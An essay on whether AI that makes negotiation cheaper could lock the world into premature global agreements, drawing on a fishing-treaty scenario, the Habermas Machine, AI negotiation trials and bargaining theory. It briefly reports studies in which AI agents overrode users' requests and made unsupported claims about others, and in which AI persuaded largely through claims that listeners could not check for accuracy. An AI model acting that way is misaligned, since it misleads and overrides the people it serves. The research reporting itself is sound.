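# Whether Cheaper Coordination from AI Raises the Risk of Premature Global Consensus

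## What would make a global consensus premature

A global consensus exists when nearly all powerful actors hold the same view, or live under the same rules, on some important matter. Some have served the world well. For example, every country has joined the treaty against the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A consensus is premature when it becomes hard to reverse before anyone could reasonably have found its serious errors. Artificial intelligence may make agreements much easier to find, negotiate and enforce. Most people who write about that prospect expect it to bring considerable benefits, but it might also lead the world to settle some things too soon.

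Suppose the fishing nations want a single worldwide rule on which fish a boat may keep. Each government sends an AI negotiator, and within four weeks every state has signed a treaty requiring crews to throw back fish under a minimum size, so that young fish live long enough to spawn. Cameras on the boats check the catch. But because crews now take the big fish and leave the small ones, the fish that mature early and stay small have the most offspring, and over twenty years the stocks come to consist of smaller and smaller fish. Catches fall in every ocean at once. Warming water would explain the fall about as well as the rule does, and no coast has fished under a different rule, so there is no comparison to show which is responsible. By then the nets, processing plants and quotas have all been designed around the treaty.

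Nobody has negotiated such a treaty. Only the speed in this scenario has some support, and that support comes from two forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that negotiation tools could simulate thousands of hours of bargaining before they propose anything, and *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes automated negotiation that would find complicated bargains "in minutes". For comparison, the third United Nations conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973 and adopted its convention in 1982.

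### Coordination costs

Coordination costs, which economists call transaction costs, account for much of the nine years of talks. They are the time, money and effort that people need to find partners, bargain, reach an agreement, and then monitor and enforce it. In the fishing case, they include working out which states matter, learning what each would accept, watching thousands of boats, and punishing cheats. When these costs are high enough, a deal that would benefit everybody does not happen. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes tools for each of these jobs, from matching partners to arbitrating disputes.

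In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect AI to make it cheaper to process information, detect fraud, monitor compliance and commit credibly to contracts. They cite the Coase theorem, which predicts that as transaction costs approach zero, people bargain their way to an efficient outcome whoever held the rights at the start. An outcome is efficient in this sense if no one can gain further without someone else losing, given what the parties want. The theorem therefore offers no protection against a mistake that all the parties share. Goldstein and Salib note that failures of information can persist where transaction costs are low, and the worry about premature consensus begins with those failures.

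The difficulty of coordinating also has the unintended effect of keeping the world varied, because states that cannot agree go on doing different things.

### Facts, values, rules and procedures

Whether a consensus is premature depends heavily on what the agreement is about. The fishing nations could agree on a fact (a minimum catch size protects the stock), on a value (the suffering of fish does not count), on a substantive rule (the size limit itself), or on a procedure for deciding later (a panel reviews the limit every five years, and a two-thirds vote changes it).

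Evidence can expose a factual error, and a bad rule usually has bad consequences that somebody can eventually measure. Errors about values are harder to detect. If every government wrongly agrees that fish suffering does not count, catch figures will never reveal the mistake, and people may even take the agreement as evidence that the governments are right.

Agreement on a procedure is the least worrying kind, since it leaves the answer open. Goldstein and Salib make this case for democracy, which they call a "meta-institution", a set of institutions for changing other institutions. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge.

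Procedures can still do harm. Someone has to decide who votes, what the panel may look at and how large a majority a change requires, and a mistake in any of these damages the means of correcting mistakes. Forethought observes that voting procedures, charters and treaty provisions create incentives that play out over time, "often in ways the framers didn't anticipate".

Agreeing on a procedure can also settle many substantive questions. The best-known proposal for a worldwide agreement to decide later is the long reflection. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* describes it as a period in which humanity would first push the risk of extinction very low, then avoid irreversible decisions while it works out what it ought to do. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposal "spectacularly bad" and collects the lengths its supporters have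 suggested, which run from centuries to perhaps a million years. Goldstein and Salib calculate that at 3 per cent growth a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted 200 years to think before radical change would first have to stop growing. They wonder whether that would mean bans on space settlement and AI development. People who agreed only to "reflect first" would therefore also have agreed to end growth, and possibly to those bans.

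### Three times

An agreement is premature when it is reached quickly, its errors take a long time to appear, and it takes a long time to revise. A rule that the world adopts in a month and can drop in a month may be badly wrong without being premature. A permanent rule is not premature either if people tried the alternatives for long enough before adopting it.

Suppose one country adopts the fishing treaty's size limit on the day the talks open, the limit has a flaw that takes twenty years to show, and the treaty, once signed, covers every country.

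| | Agreement takes | Flaw shows after | Revision takes | Years the whole world lives with the flaw | Successive agreements before the flaw shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 years | 20 years | 15 years | 25 | 2 |
| AI makes everything ten times faster | 1 year | 2 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 | 2 |
| AI speeds up agreement only | 1 month | 20 years | 15 years | 35 | 240 |
| AI speeds up agreement and revision | 1 month | 20 years | 1 month | 20 | 240 |

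If AI shortens all three times in proportion, the risk does not necessarily rise, and the world spends far fewer years under the bad rule. If AI mainly shortens the time to agreement, the world adopts the rule ten years sooner and lives with the flaw for ten more years. Those ten years of slow talks were useful only because people on other coasts were fishing under other rules in the meantime. If the flaw had taken eight years to show, the slow negotiators could have seen it before they signed.

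The bottom row counts against the worry. Errors appear no sooner than they do now, yet the world does better than it does without AI because it can reverse agreements quickly. Revision is also a negotiation, so the same tools ought to speed it up. They may not if the people who gain from the rule can block any change, or if much else now depends on it. As the last column shows, month-long talks leave room for 240 successive agreements before the first one's flaw comes to light, and some of those will assume that the first one is sound.

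AI might also shorten the time to discovery, though it wouldn't speed up natural processes such as fish breeding. For questions of value, Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of human reflection in an hour and reaches a verdict vastly different from what people believe. Either society must obey, which they regard as illiberal, or the AI has to argue its case like anyone else and may well fail to persuade. Society could therefore be as slow to revise its values as before, even with AI that reflects much faster than people.

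Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports a related mismatch in bureaucracies. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Sèb Krier argue that AI makes monitoring easier, which pushes organisations towards central control unless appeals and civil-liberties safeguards advance alongside it. Their argument is about the state and its citizens, but the danger there also comes from one capacity growing faster than the ones that correct it.

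### The five steps

For cheaper coordination to produce a premature global consensus, five things have to happen.

1. AI makes agreement much cheaper, for governments as well as for firms.
2. The cheaper agreements become global, where they might have remained a patchwork of local deals.
3. The parties judge less independently than their number suggests, because they copy one another or rely on the same AI systems, and so they tend to be wrong about the same things.
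4. The errors stay hidden for a long time.
5. When the errors do appear, the agreement resists reversal, and in the worst case it ends in lock-in, a large and lasting fall in the range of values or institutions the future might still adopt.

This five-step argument can be unlikely as a whole even if each step sounds likely. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody has estimated the real probabilities. Still, a failed step weakens the worry but doesn't always end it. For example, judges who think quite independently can all be wrong, and a rule that covers two thirds of humanity might be nearly as hard to undo as one that covers everybody.

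Some people doubt the early steps. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses. The short post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* considers whether AI might transform coordination before it transforms anything else. One reader replied that people have tried very hard to solve coordination problems for a long time, and that these are "probably the last thing to be solved, or not at all". A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thinks the UN, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the EU are all getting weaker. These are opinions, but the long record of failed coordination is a fair reason to doubt that cheap software will solve the problem.

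### Where the worry comes from

The oldest part of the case against premature consensus is Mill's argument for comparing ways of life. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that since people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, there should be "different experiments of living", so that the worth of each way of life could be proved in practice. He thought unity of opinion was undesirable "unless resulting from the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions". He took inherited custom as evidence of what experience had taught other people, but their experience might have been too narrow, they might have misread it, or its lessons might not suit the person now asked to follow them.

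Mill's argument supports variety among treaties only by extension, because he was defending individuals against the pressure of their neighbours. He also limited the freedom to experiment to conduct that does not injure others, and overfishing a shared ocean plainly injures others. His argument therefore gives little support to variety where one state's experiment endangers the rest.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) named an extreme form of global agreement. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government could be one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship. Bostrom would also count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to accept the same basic values. A moral code whose followers give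 preferential treatment to one another could be one too. Once enough people follow such a code and can check who else does, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join.

Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble for space. Bostrom weighs this large benefit against the risk that comes when "all the eggs are in one basket". Today, if one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, better technology can filter in from abroad, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does things differently. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to make these remedies possible, though Bostrom adds that a good one might deliberately keep different societies going inside itself. A bad singleton might also last for ever, but the causes he names for that are surveillance, mind control and other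 security technology. His paper leaves open whether an agreement that people entered freely could become as durable without such tools.

### Who has made the argument

No well-known published argument covers all five steps with AI as the cause. Hanson comes closest, though he has a different cause in mind. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. In the Overcoming Bias post *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he concedes that if futarchy works as well as he hopes, the world will get "a lot more governance". In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on the same blog, he repeats his expectation that organisations would grow larger, perhaps up to a world government.

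Hanson also thinks that something like premature consensus already exists. In the Overcoming Bias post *The World Forager Elite*, he claims that elites everywhere talk to one another and settle on a view, and that regulators then follow because they fear being blamed for standing out. His main example is the radio spectrum. He says the United States dropped a workable system of property rights in frequencies, and nearly every other country copied the worse replacement for decades. He argues that policy now varies more over time than from place to place, and that the world tries far too few alternatives. He offers examples but no measurements, and readers dispute his interpretation. One suggests that regulators converge on best practice, and another that they are reacting to accidents and to the families of victims. If Hanson is right, the case for worrying about AI is stronger because worldwide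 agreement on bad rules already happens, but also weaker because it happens without AI making bargaining easier.

Writers on AI have mostly focused on other risks. Forethought lists the harms of coordination tools as collusion between companies, coups, and more selfishness and crime. *Here Are The Pathways*, a map of routes to lock-in by the founder of Formation Research, covers AI takeover, AI-backed coups, war between great powers, democratic decline and concentrated economic power. It includes AI that helps people cooperate among the remedies. One commenter objected that the map left out a future fixed on the wrong values, possibly one that is "good but insufficiently flourishing", and the author agreed. A premature consensus could easily take that form.

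In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant guesses that avoidable failures of deliberation pose a 10 per cent risk, mainly because people could lock in a suboptimal view, and that harder failures add another 10 per cent. Another participant puts a similar risk above 50 per cent. Both figures are guesses, and people could lock in their own views without any worldwide agreement.

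Goldstein and Salib give the most direct treatment of lock-in by agreement, and they doubt it would happen. They consider a scenario from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution with detailed goals and the power to defend itself. They see no reason why a broad range of actors in a plural, liberal world would accept this, since the promise of democracy is precisely that no such permanent consolidation will take place. They grant that AI could make bargains very strong and long-lasting, but say it is not clear why bargainers would want that. Their argument is persuasive against a single founding treaty. It has less force against the fishing case, where no government ever votes on consolidation and each signs a sensible-looking rule about the size of fish.

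## How AI lowers the cost of reaching agreement

The first of the five steps is that AI makes agreement much easier to reach. In experiments, AI is already good at some of the tasks involved in reaching an agreement, though most of these experiments used volunteers and small stakes. It does much less to address the reasons rival states refuse to agree.

### The work that goes into an agreement

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider markets in which AI agents (programs that act on behalf of a person or firm) search, negotiate and pay. They think such agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Forethought's sketches describe how the tools might work at each stage.

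Each user's assistant would build a private profile of what the user wants and can offer, search a shared registry for possible partners, and reveal only enough to show whether a match is worth pursuing. Easier searching can also overload a market. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where agents that can send a tailored letter to every employer leave employers with so many letters that it is harder to pick the right person. Diplomats gain little from help finding partners, since there are fewer than 200 states and they already know one another.

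Working out what people want is harder. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent can learn from a short conversation. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and had an agent trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agents' rankings matched their owners' on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people; bad trading mattered much less. A fisheries ministry would be harder to represent than a single reader, because its own officials disagree.

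Forethought describes a drafting system that interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they agree, and revises a proposal until it has broad support. It also describes a bargaining system in which each party would have an AI delegate, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral mediator that receives confidential information from both sides and shares none of it. AI agents are limited only by computing power, not by time as human negotiators are, so they can start early and hold many negotiations at once. A treaty among 190 states involves almost 18,000 pairs of governments. Diplomats manage this by forming blocs, but agents could in principle work through every pair.

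After the parties sign, an AI auditor could read one side's confidential records, answer the questions both sides agreed on, and then delete the data. AI adjudicators could hear disputes, explain their rulings and release money held in escrow, with human judges available on appeal for a higher fee. Their main benefit would be to enable deals that people now avoid because a dispute would cost too much. Forethought thinks that group facilitation is fairly feasible with present technology, but that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation needs or the provable neutrality that full arbitration needs.

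### The Habermas Machine

Deliberation can take a very long time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States redesigned its rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates all took part, and doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took twenty years.

The best-known attempt to speed up this kind of work is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

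Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. A language model then drafted many possible group statements (the later essay gives 32 as an example). A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the top statements. People then ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce a revised set in the same way. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

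Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent, a modest lead over amateurs. The difference in speed was larger, with the machine taking seconds and the human mediators several minutes.

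Views also moved closer together. Agreement was measured as the gap between the two sides' shares of a group, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In another 75 groups, people read one another's opinions without any mediation, and the score did not change. Mediation therefore seems to have caused the shift, but the mediator may not have to be an AI, since views converged in much the same way when a human's statement won the vote.

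The majority also grew more often than the minority, in roughly 30 per cent of discussions compared with 20 to 26 per cent. In a trial assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, separate groups tended to shift the same way on five of nine questions. Support for easier asylum rules, for instance, rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements had caused the common shifts and found none.

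None of this shows that the groups ended up closer to the truth. The researchers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and it does not check facts. They acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. The system makes it easier for people to find wording they can all accept, whether or not their shared view is correct.

It also requires a lot of work from participants. *Habermolt (2026)* points out that users of such systems must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Human attention remains the limit, and the obvious way past it is to have an AI representative deliberate on a person's behalf, as the paper proposes.

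### Trials of mediation and delegation

Getting people to endorse a statement is easier than getting them to settle a dispute. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI playing the buyer. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

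| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But the AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, and the sellers' messages became less angry, fearful and sad after it spoke. It may also have helped people find better deals when the two sides cared about different things, though that result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued each issue. Mediators in real disputes rarely know that, and the parties often have good reason to hide it.

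Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) went further and left people out of the bargaining. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them for a week without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then handed over the actual goods.

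In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People did not notice the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had tried both, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. If the same happened between governments, a state represented by a weaker model could sign a bad treaty and be satisfied with it, so its consent would be weak evidence that the terms were good.

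People who keep control over decisions when bargaining with AI tend to lose some of the gains. In *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, in which they could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The AI's proposals created more total value than the players' own. But people who received the proposals as advice often changed or ignored them, and their trades fell back towards what people achieve unaided. Delegates did better only because nobody could override them. In these games, where the payoffs were fixed, human review only reduced the gains. When nobody yet knows the payoffs, as with a new fishing rule, the same review might allow someone to notice a mistake, but the games could not test this.

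The advantage of delegation also has limits. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several people share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly describes agents that work well when they can use one another as tools but struggle with long-lived equals that have their own goals. Diplomacy involves dealing with such equals, as does the decentralised bargaining between personal agents that Sèb Krier favours, so this weakness is an obstacle to both. For now the results favour a single shared mediator, although mediators built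 on one model would share its mistakes.

Businesses will probably adopt AI negotiating agents, since they can start with small contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)* notes that automated purchasing lets firms bargain with suppliers who were never worth a human negotiator's time. Both the gains and any systematic errors in how the agent bargains then spread across thousands of contracts.

### Persuasion as a route to assent

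An AI can also produce agreement by changing what one side wants or believes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems competed with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

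The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false. Agreement gained in this way is weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

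Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a monthly payment had shifted by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The covert version had few chances to work because basic income never came up for 40 per cent of the people assigned to it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics.

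The two experiments suggest that AI persuades well once people discuss a subject, but that most people seldom do. Neither experiment tested negotiators, who discuss subjects for a living. But negotiators also have instructions, advisers and probably an AI of their own, so they should be harder to persuade than survey volunteers.

The AI's effect on opinions also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections, because a voter persuaded months beforehand may have changed her mind back by the time she votes. It is less reassuring about treaties, which still bind a government after its ministers change their minds.

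### Deals that fail even when talk is free

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile bargains must fail no matter how easily people can communicate. Their theorem covers one seller and one buyer bargaining over one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them but not to the other, and neither can be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both. If both take part voluntarily and act in their own interests, and no outsider contributes money, no procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

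Getting both sides of a sale to be honest about their limits is too expensive. A buyer who would pay £80 has a reason to claim that £60 is the limit, and a seller who would take £40 has a reason to hold out for £55. To make honesty the best policy for both, a mediator would have to charge the buyer only the seller's minimum and pay the seller the buyer's maximum. On every sale, it would lose the full value the sale created, which in this case is £40.

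The standard example shows how much this matters. Let the buyer's value and the seller's value each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of each other. If *x* is the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, its probability density is 1 − *x*. A mediator who could read minds would arrange a trade whenever *x* is above zero, and the average gain per meeting would be

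∫₀¹ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6.

The best procedure that real, self-interested parties can use produces a trade only when *x* is at least 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64,

which is about 84 per cent of 1/6. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 and a seller who values it at 0.4 walk away from each other, although both could have gained. Trades happen in 28 per cent of meetings when 50 per cent would have been worthwhile. The lost deals are the ones with the least to gain, which is why so much of the value survives.

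The theorem covers every procedure that meets its conditions, so faster messages, more rounds or a cleverer mediator cannot raise the 84 per cent. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator, and hopes for designs in which this rarely helps them. AI still has plenty of room to help, because real negotiations also lose deals to delay, confusion and legal fees, and reducing these can recover those deals.

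AI might also change the conditions of bargaining, for example by bundling issues. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that when the same parties face many similar, independent decisions, a rule that links them can nearly eliminate the loss caused by parties misstating their preferences, roughly because nobody can claim that every issue is their top priority. People find it hard to bargain over hundreds of issues at once, but software should be able to do it much more easily.

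The other way is to make private information provable. The theorem assumes that the buyer cannot prove how much she values the item. If a trusted AI auditor could inspect her accounts and confirm that she values it at 0.6, and confirm that the seller values it at 0.4, they could trade at 0.5. Disclosure might then spread by itself, because once buyers with small budgets can prove that their budgets are small, a buyer who refuses inspection will seem to have a large one.

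However, an auditor can only confirm what is recorded, such as a fishing company's costs. It cannot confirm the smallest fish size that a government would accept, because that depends on the next election and on arguments inside the cabinet, and the ministers themselves may not know it until they have to decide.

### What keeps states apart

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Two of his main answers were that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Easier drafting and bargaining help with neither problem. Better verification helps with the first, but it helps with the second only if the other side can detect cheating in time to respond.

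Governments finished negotiating the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and then built a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. The difficulty of negotiating a text cannot explain this delay. Distrust explains part of it. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, some opponents argued that small secret tests could escape detection. Better monitoring might have won over some of them, but not those who wanted to keep the option of testing.

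Talks about AI seem to have a similar problem. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, "when the costs of inaction become too great to ignore". A crisis makes failing to agree more damaging, but it doesn't make a treaty easier to draft or negotiate. If Chatham House is right, governments lack the willingness to agree far more than the capacity to negotiate, and better software would not have broken the deadlock. By December 2026 there was still no binding worldwide treaty on advanced AI.

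The claim that AI makes agreement easier is much stronger for some subjects than for others. States often want broadly compatible things from technical standards, customs procedures or fishing rules, but the number of parties and the amount of detail slow negotiations. AI could speed up those agreements considerably. It would probably do little to help rivals who want different things agree on arms control, at least in normal times.

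A crisis could make governments that had refused to agree for years suddenly want an agreement. AI could give them a text within days, along with a plausible account of what every other government would accept. Today, drafting and negotiation take months, which gives critics some time to find the flaws. If AI shortens that process, the agreements with the highest stakes might get the least scrutiny.

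## Whether cheaper bargaining leads to one agreement or many

The strongest reply to the worry about premature consensus is that easier bargaining could produce thousands of different deals instead of one. If every coast can easily negotiate its own fishing rule, nobody needs a worldwide minimum catch size, and people will notice a mistake on one coast when they compare its catches with the next coast's.

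### Why uniform rules exist

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. He argues that people who bother one another with noise, fumes or building plans could often agree on terms that suit them all, but that high coordination costs usually prevent it. The state therefore imposes one rule on everybody, although its officials cannot know who suffers badly and who hardly minds. If AI agents make bargaining very cheap, as Shahidi and colleagues also expect, much of the reason for a uniform rule disappears.

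In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that asks a high price to let diesel vehicles into the street. A delivery lorry's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then either pays the residents or reroutes the lorry. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, the other agents drop their price to zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work better than a ban. Suppose sending the lorry on a detour costs £6. The residents of one street would accept the fumes for £4 in total, and those of a second street, where the child lives, would want £9.

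| Arrangement | First street | Second street | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | £4 of harm | £9 of harm | £13 |
| Diesel ban on both streets | £6 detour | £6 detour | £12 |
| Street-by-street bargaining | £4 of harm, with compensation | £6 detour | £10 |

Bargaining saves £2 compared with the ban. If negotiating costs more than £1 per street, the ban is the better choice. According to Krier, this is why cities have bans.

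Bargains that need many people's consent are harder to strike. Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and has to satisfy every homeowner nearby, any of whom could hold out for an absurd sum. He suggests the owners form a club. Each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, software turns the entries into a single offer, and every owner receives the same price. He says overstating your minimum gains you nothing and may prevent the deal.

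But whoever names the highest figure sets the price for everyone, so people can gain by exaggerating. Suppose there are ten owners and the developer will pay up to £100,000 in total. Nine owners would accept £5,000 each and the tenth £8,000, so the lowest price that satisfies them all is £8,000 each. If any one of them claims to need £9,500, the deal still goes through and every owner receives £1,500 more. But if that owner misjudges the developer's limit and claims £10,500, nothing gets built. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when a project needs everyone's consent and nobody knows anyone else's minimum, then under fairly general conditions the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead shrinks towards zero as the group gets larger. Their result suggests that small deals are more likely to succeed than large ones, which supports Krier's prediction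 of variety but undermines his hope that whole neighbourhoods will settle their disputes this way.

Krier has two more remedies for hold-outs. Owners could pay a tax on whatever price they name, and those who veto a project could have to compensate everyone who loses from the veto. Neither remedy is voluntary, because somebody must impose it on an owner who would rather refuse. The law must also decide beforehand whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers a right to the road, and courts must enforce what the agents agree. Krier accepts all of this and wants the state to guarantee the framework. Thousands of different deals would then depend on one set of rules about rights, taxes and enforcement. That is normal within a country, but if the deals crossed borders, the framework would have to be international too, and an error in it would affect every deal.

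Krier also concedes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute simply because he needs the cash now. He proposes vouchers so that everyone can afford an agent. One reader of the Cosmos Institute blog, where the essay appeared, feared that rich people's stronger agents would get around whatever system enforces the contracts. Another thought some friction was useful because the effort people put into something shows how much they care about it. A third said that people could already put prices on much of daily life and that they "*hate* it".

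The objection most relevant to variety came from a reader who expects new bottlenecks as bargaining grows, and who would solve them with fairly large intermediary institutions. Large intermediaries tend to offer standard terms. Krier himself expects agents to settle into stable arrangements on most issues, since constant renegotiation takes substantial resources even for very advanced AI. Both points suggest less variety than the lorry example implies.

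### Trading without agreeing

People can bargain without resolving their moral disagreements or their conflicts of interest. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that both parties think make the world better by their own standards. For instance, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling on condition that Annie stops dropping litter, without either having to persuade the other.

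In the fishing case, a government that believes fish can suffer could pay its neighbour to stun the catch before killing it, even if the neighbour still thought the idea silly. Such trades give a minority view some effect and keep it alive. If every government had instead agreed that fish suffering does not count, none would make the offer.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, points out that groups with different values may each do better by compromising than by fighting for total victory. Suppose one group wants to preserve nature on Earth, and an equally strong group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people. If they fight and the winner takes everything, each gets half of what it wants on average. If the first group gets Earth and the second gets the galaxies, both can have nearly all of what they want.

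The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think such compromises are the most likely way to reach a very good future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they explain why they don't expect most people to arrive at the correct moral view and act on it. People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things help with almost any goal. The agreement could break down as technology lets people pursue their particular goals much further. For example, someone who values pleasure above all might aim for uniform bliss with few desires left, which would have little value to someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying desires.

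People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move far apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

Much of the world has moved towards liberal and democratic values, but this may not be a good guide to future convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the shift may have depended on who industrialised first and who won the wars, or on pressure to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. Mormons' beliefs changed after the rule did, and most now disapprove of polygamy. A survey of Mormons today would find sincere agreement, but the answers would not reveal that it began with coercion.

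AI advisers could help people reflect, but people may not want to act on the results. The Forethought essay gives the example of someone buying her partner a birthday present. She might suspect that after countless years of reflection she would no longer think her partner's interests matter more than a stranger's, but she would probably still buy the present.

These examples reflect a more general argument that people may not converge on the same values. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them have no desire to act on them. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would converge only if they agreed on exactly which experiences are best.

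The first half of this argument relies on a guess about how strange the truth would be. The second half is more persuasive, but it concerns convergence precise enough to capture most of the value the future could hold. A premature consensus needs far less agreement than that. Governments with quite different moral theories can all sign a rule on fish sizes, or all ignore fish suffering. So the argument gives little reassurance that a worldwide consensus won't form. If it is right, we should be more suspicious of any worldwide consensus on values, because reflection alone would be unlikely to have produced it.

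Trade works best between groups that want different things. Two sects that want the same temple for different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) identify three obstacles to trade. First, very rich groups may come to want ever more of the same resources, which leaves little to exchange. Second, some may make threats. A person who is indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless those who care pay him, and the technology that makes contracts binding would also make such threats more credible. Third, a few people may hold all the power, or a majority may ban what a minority values most.

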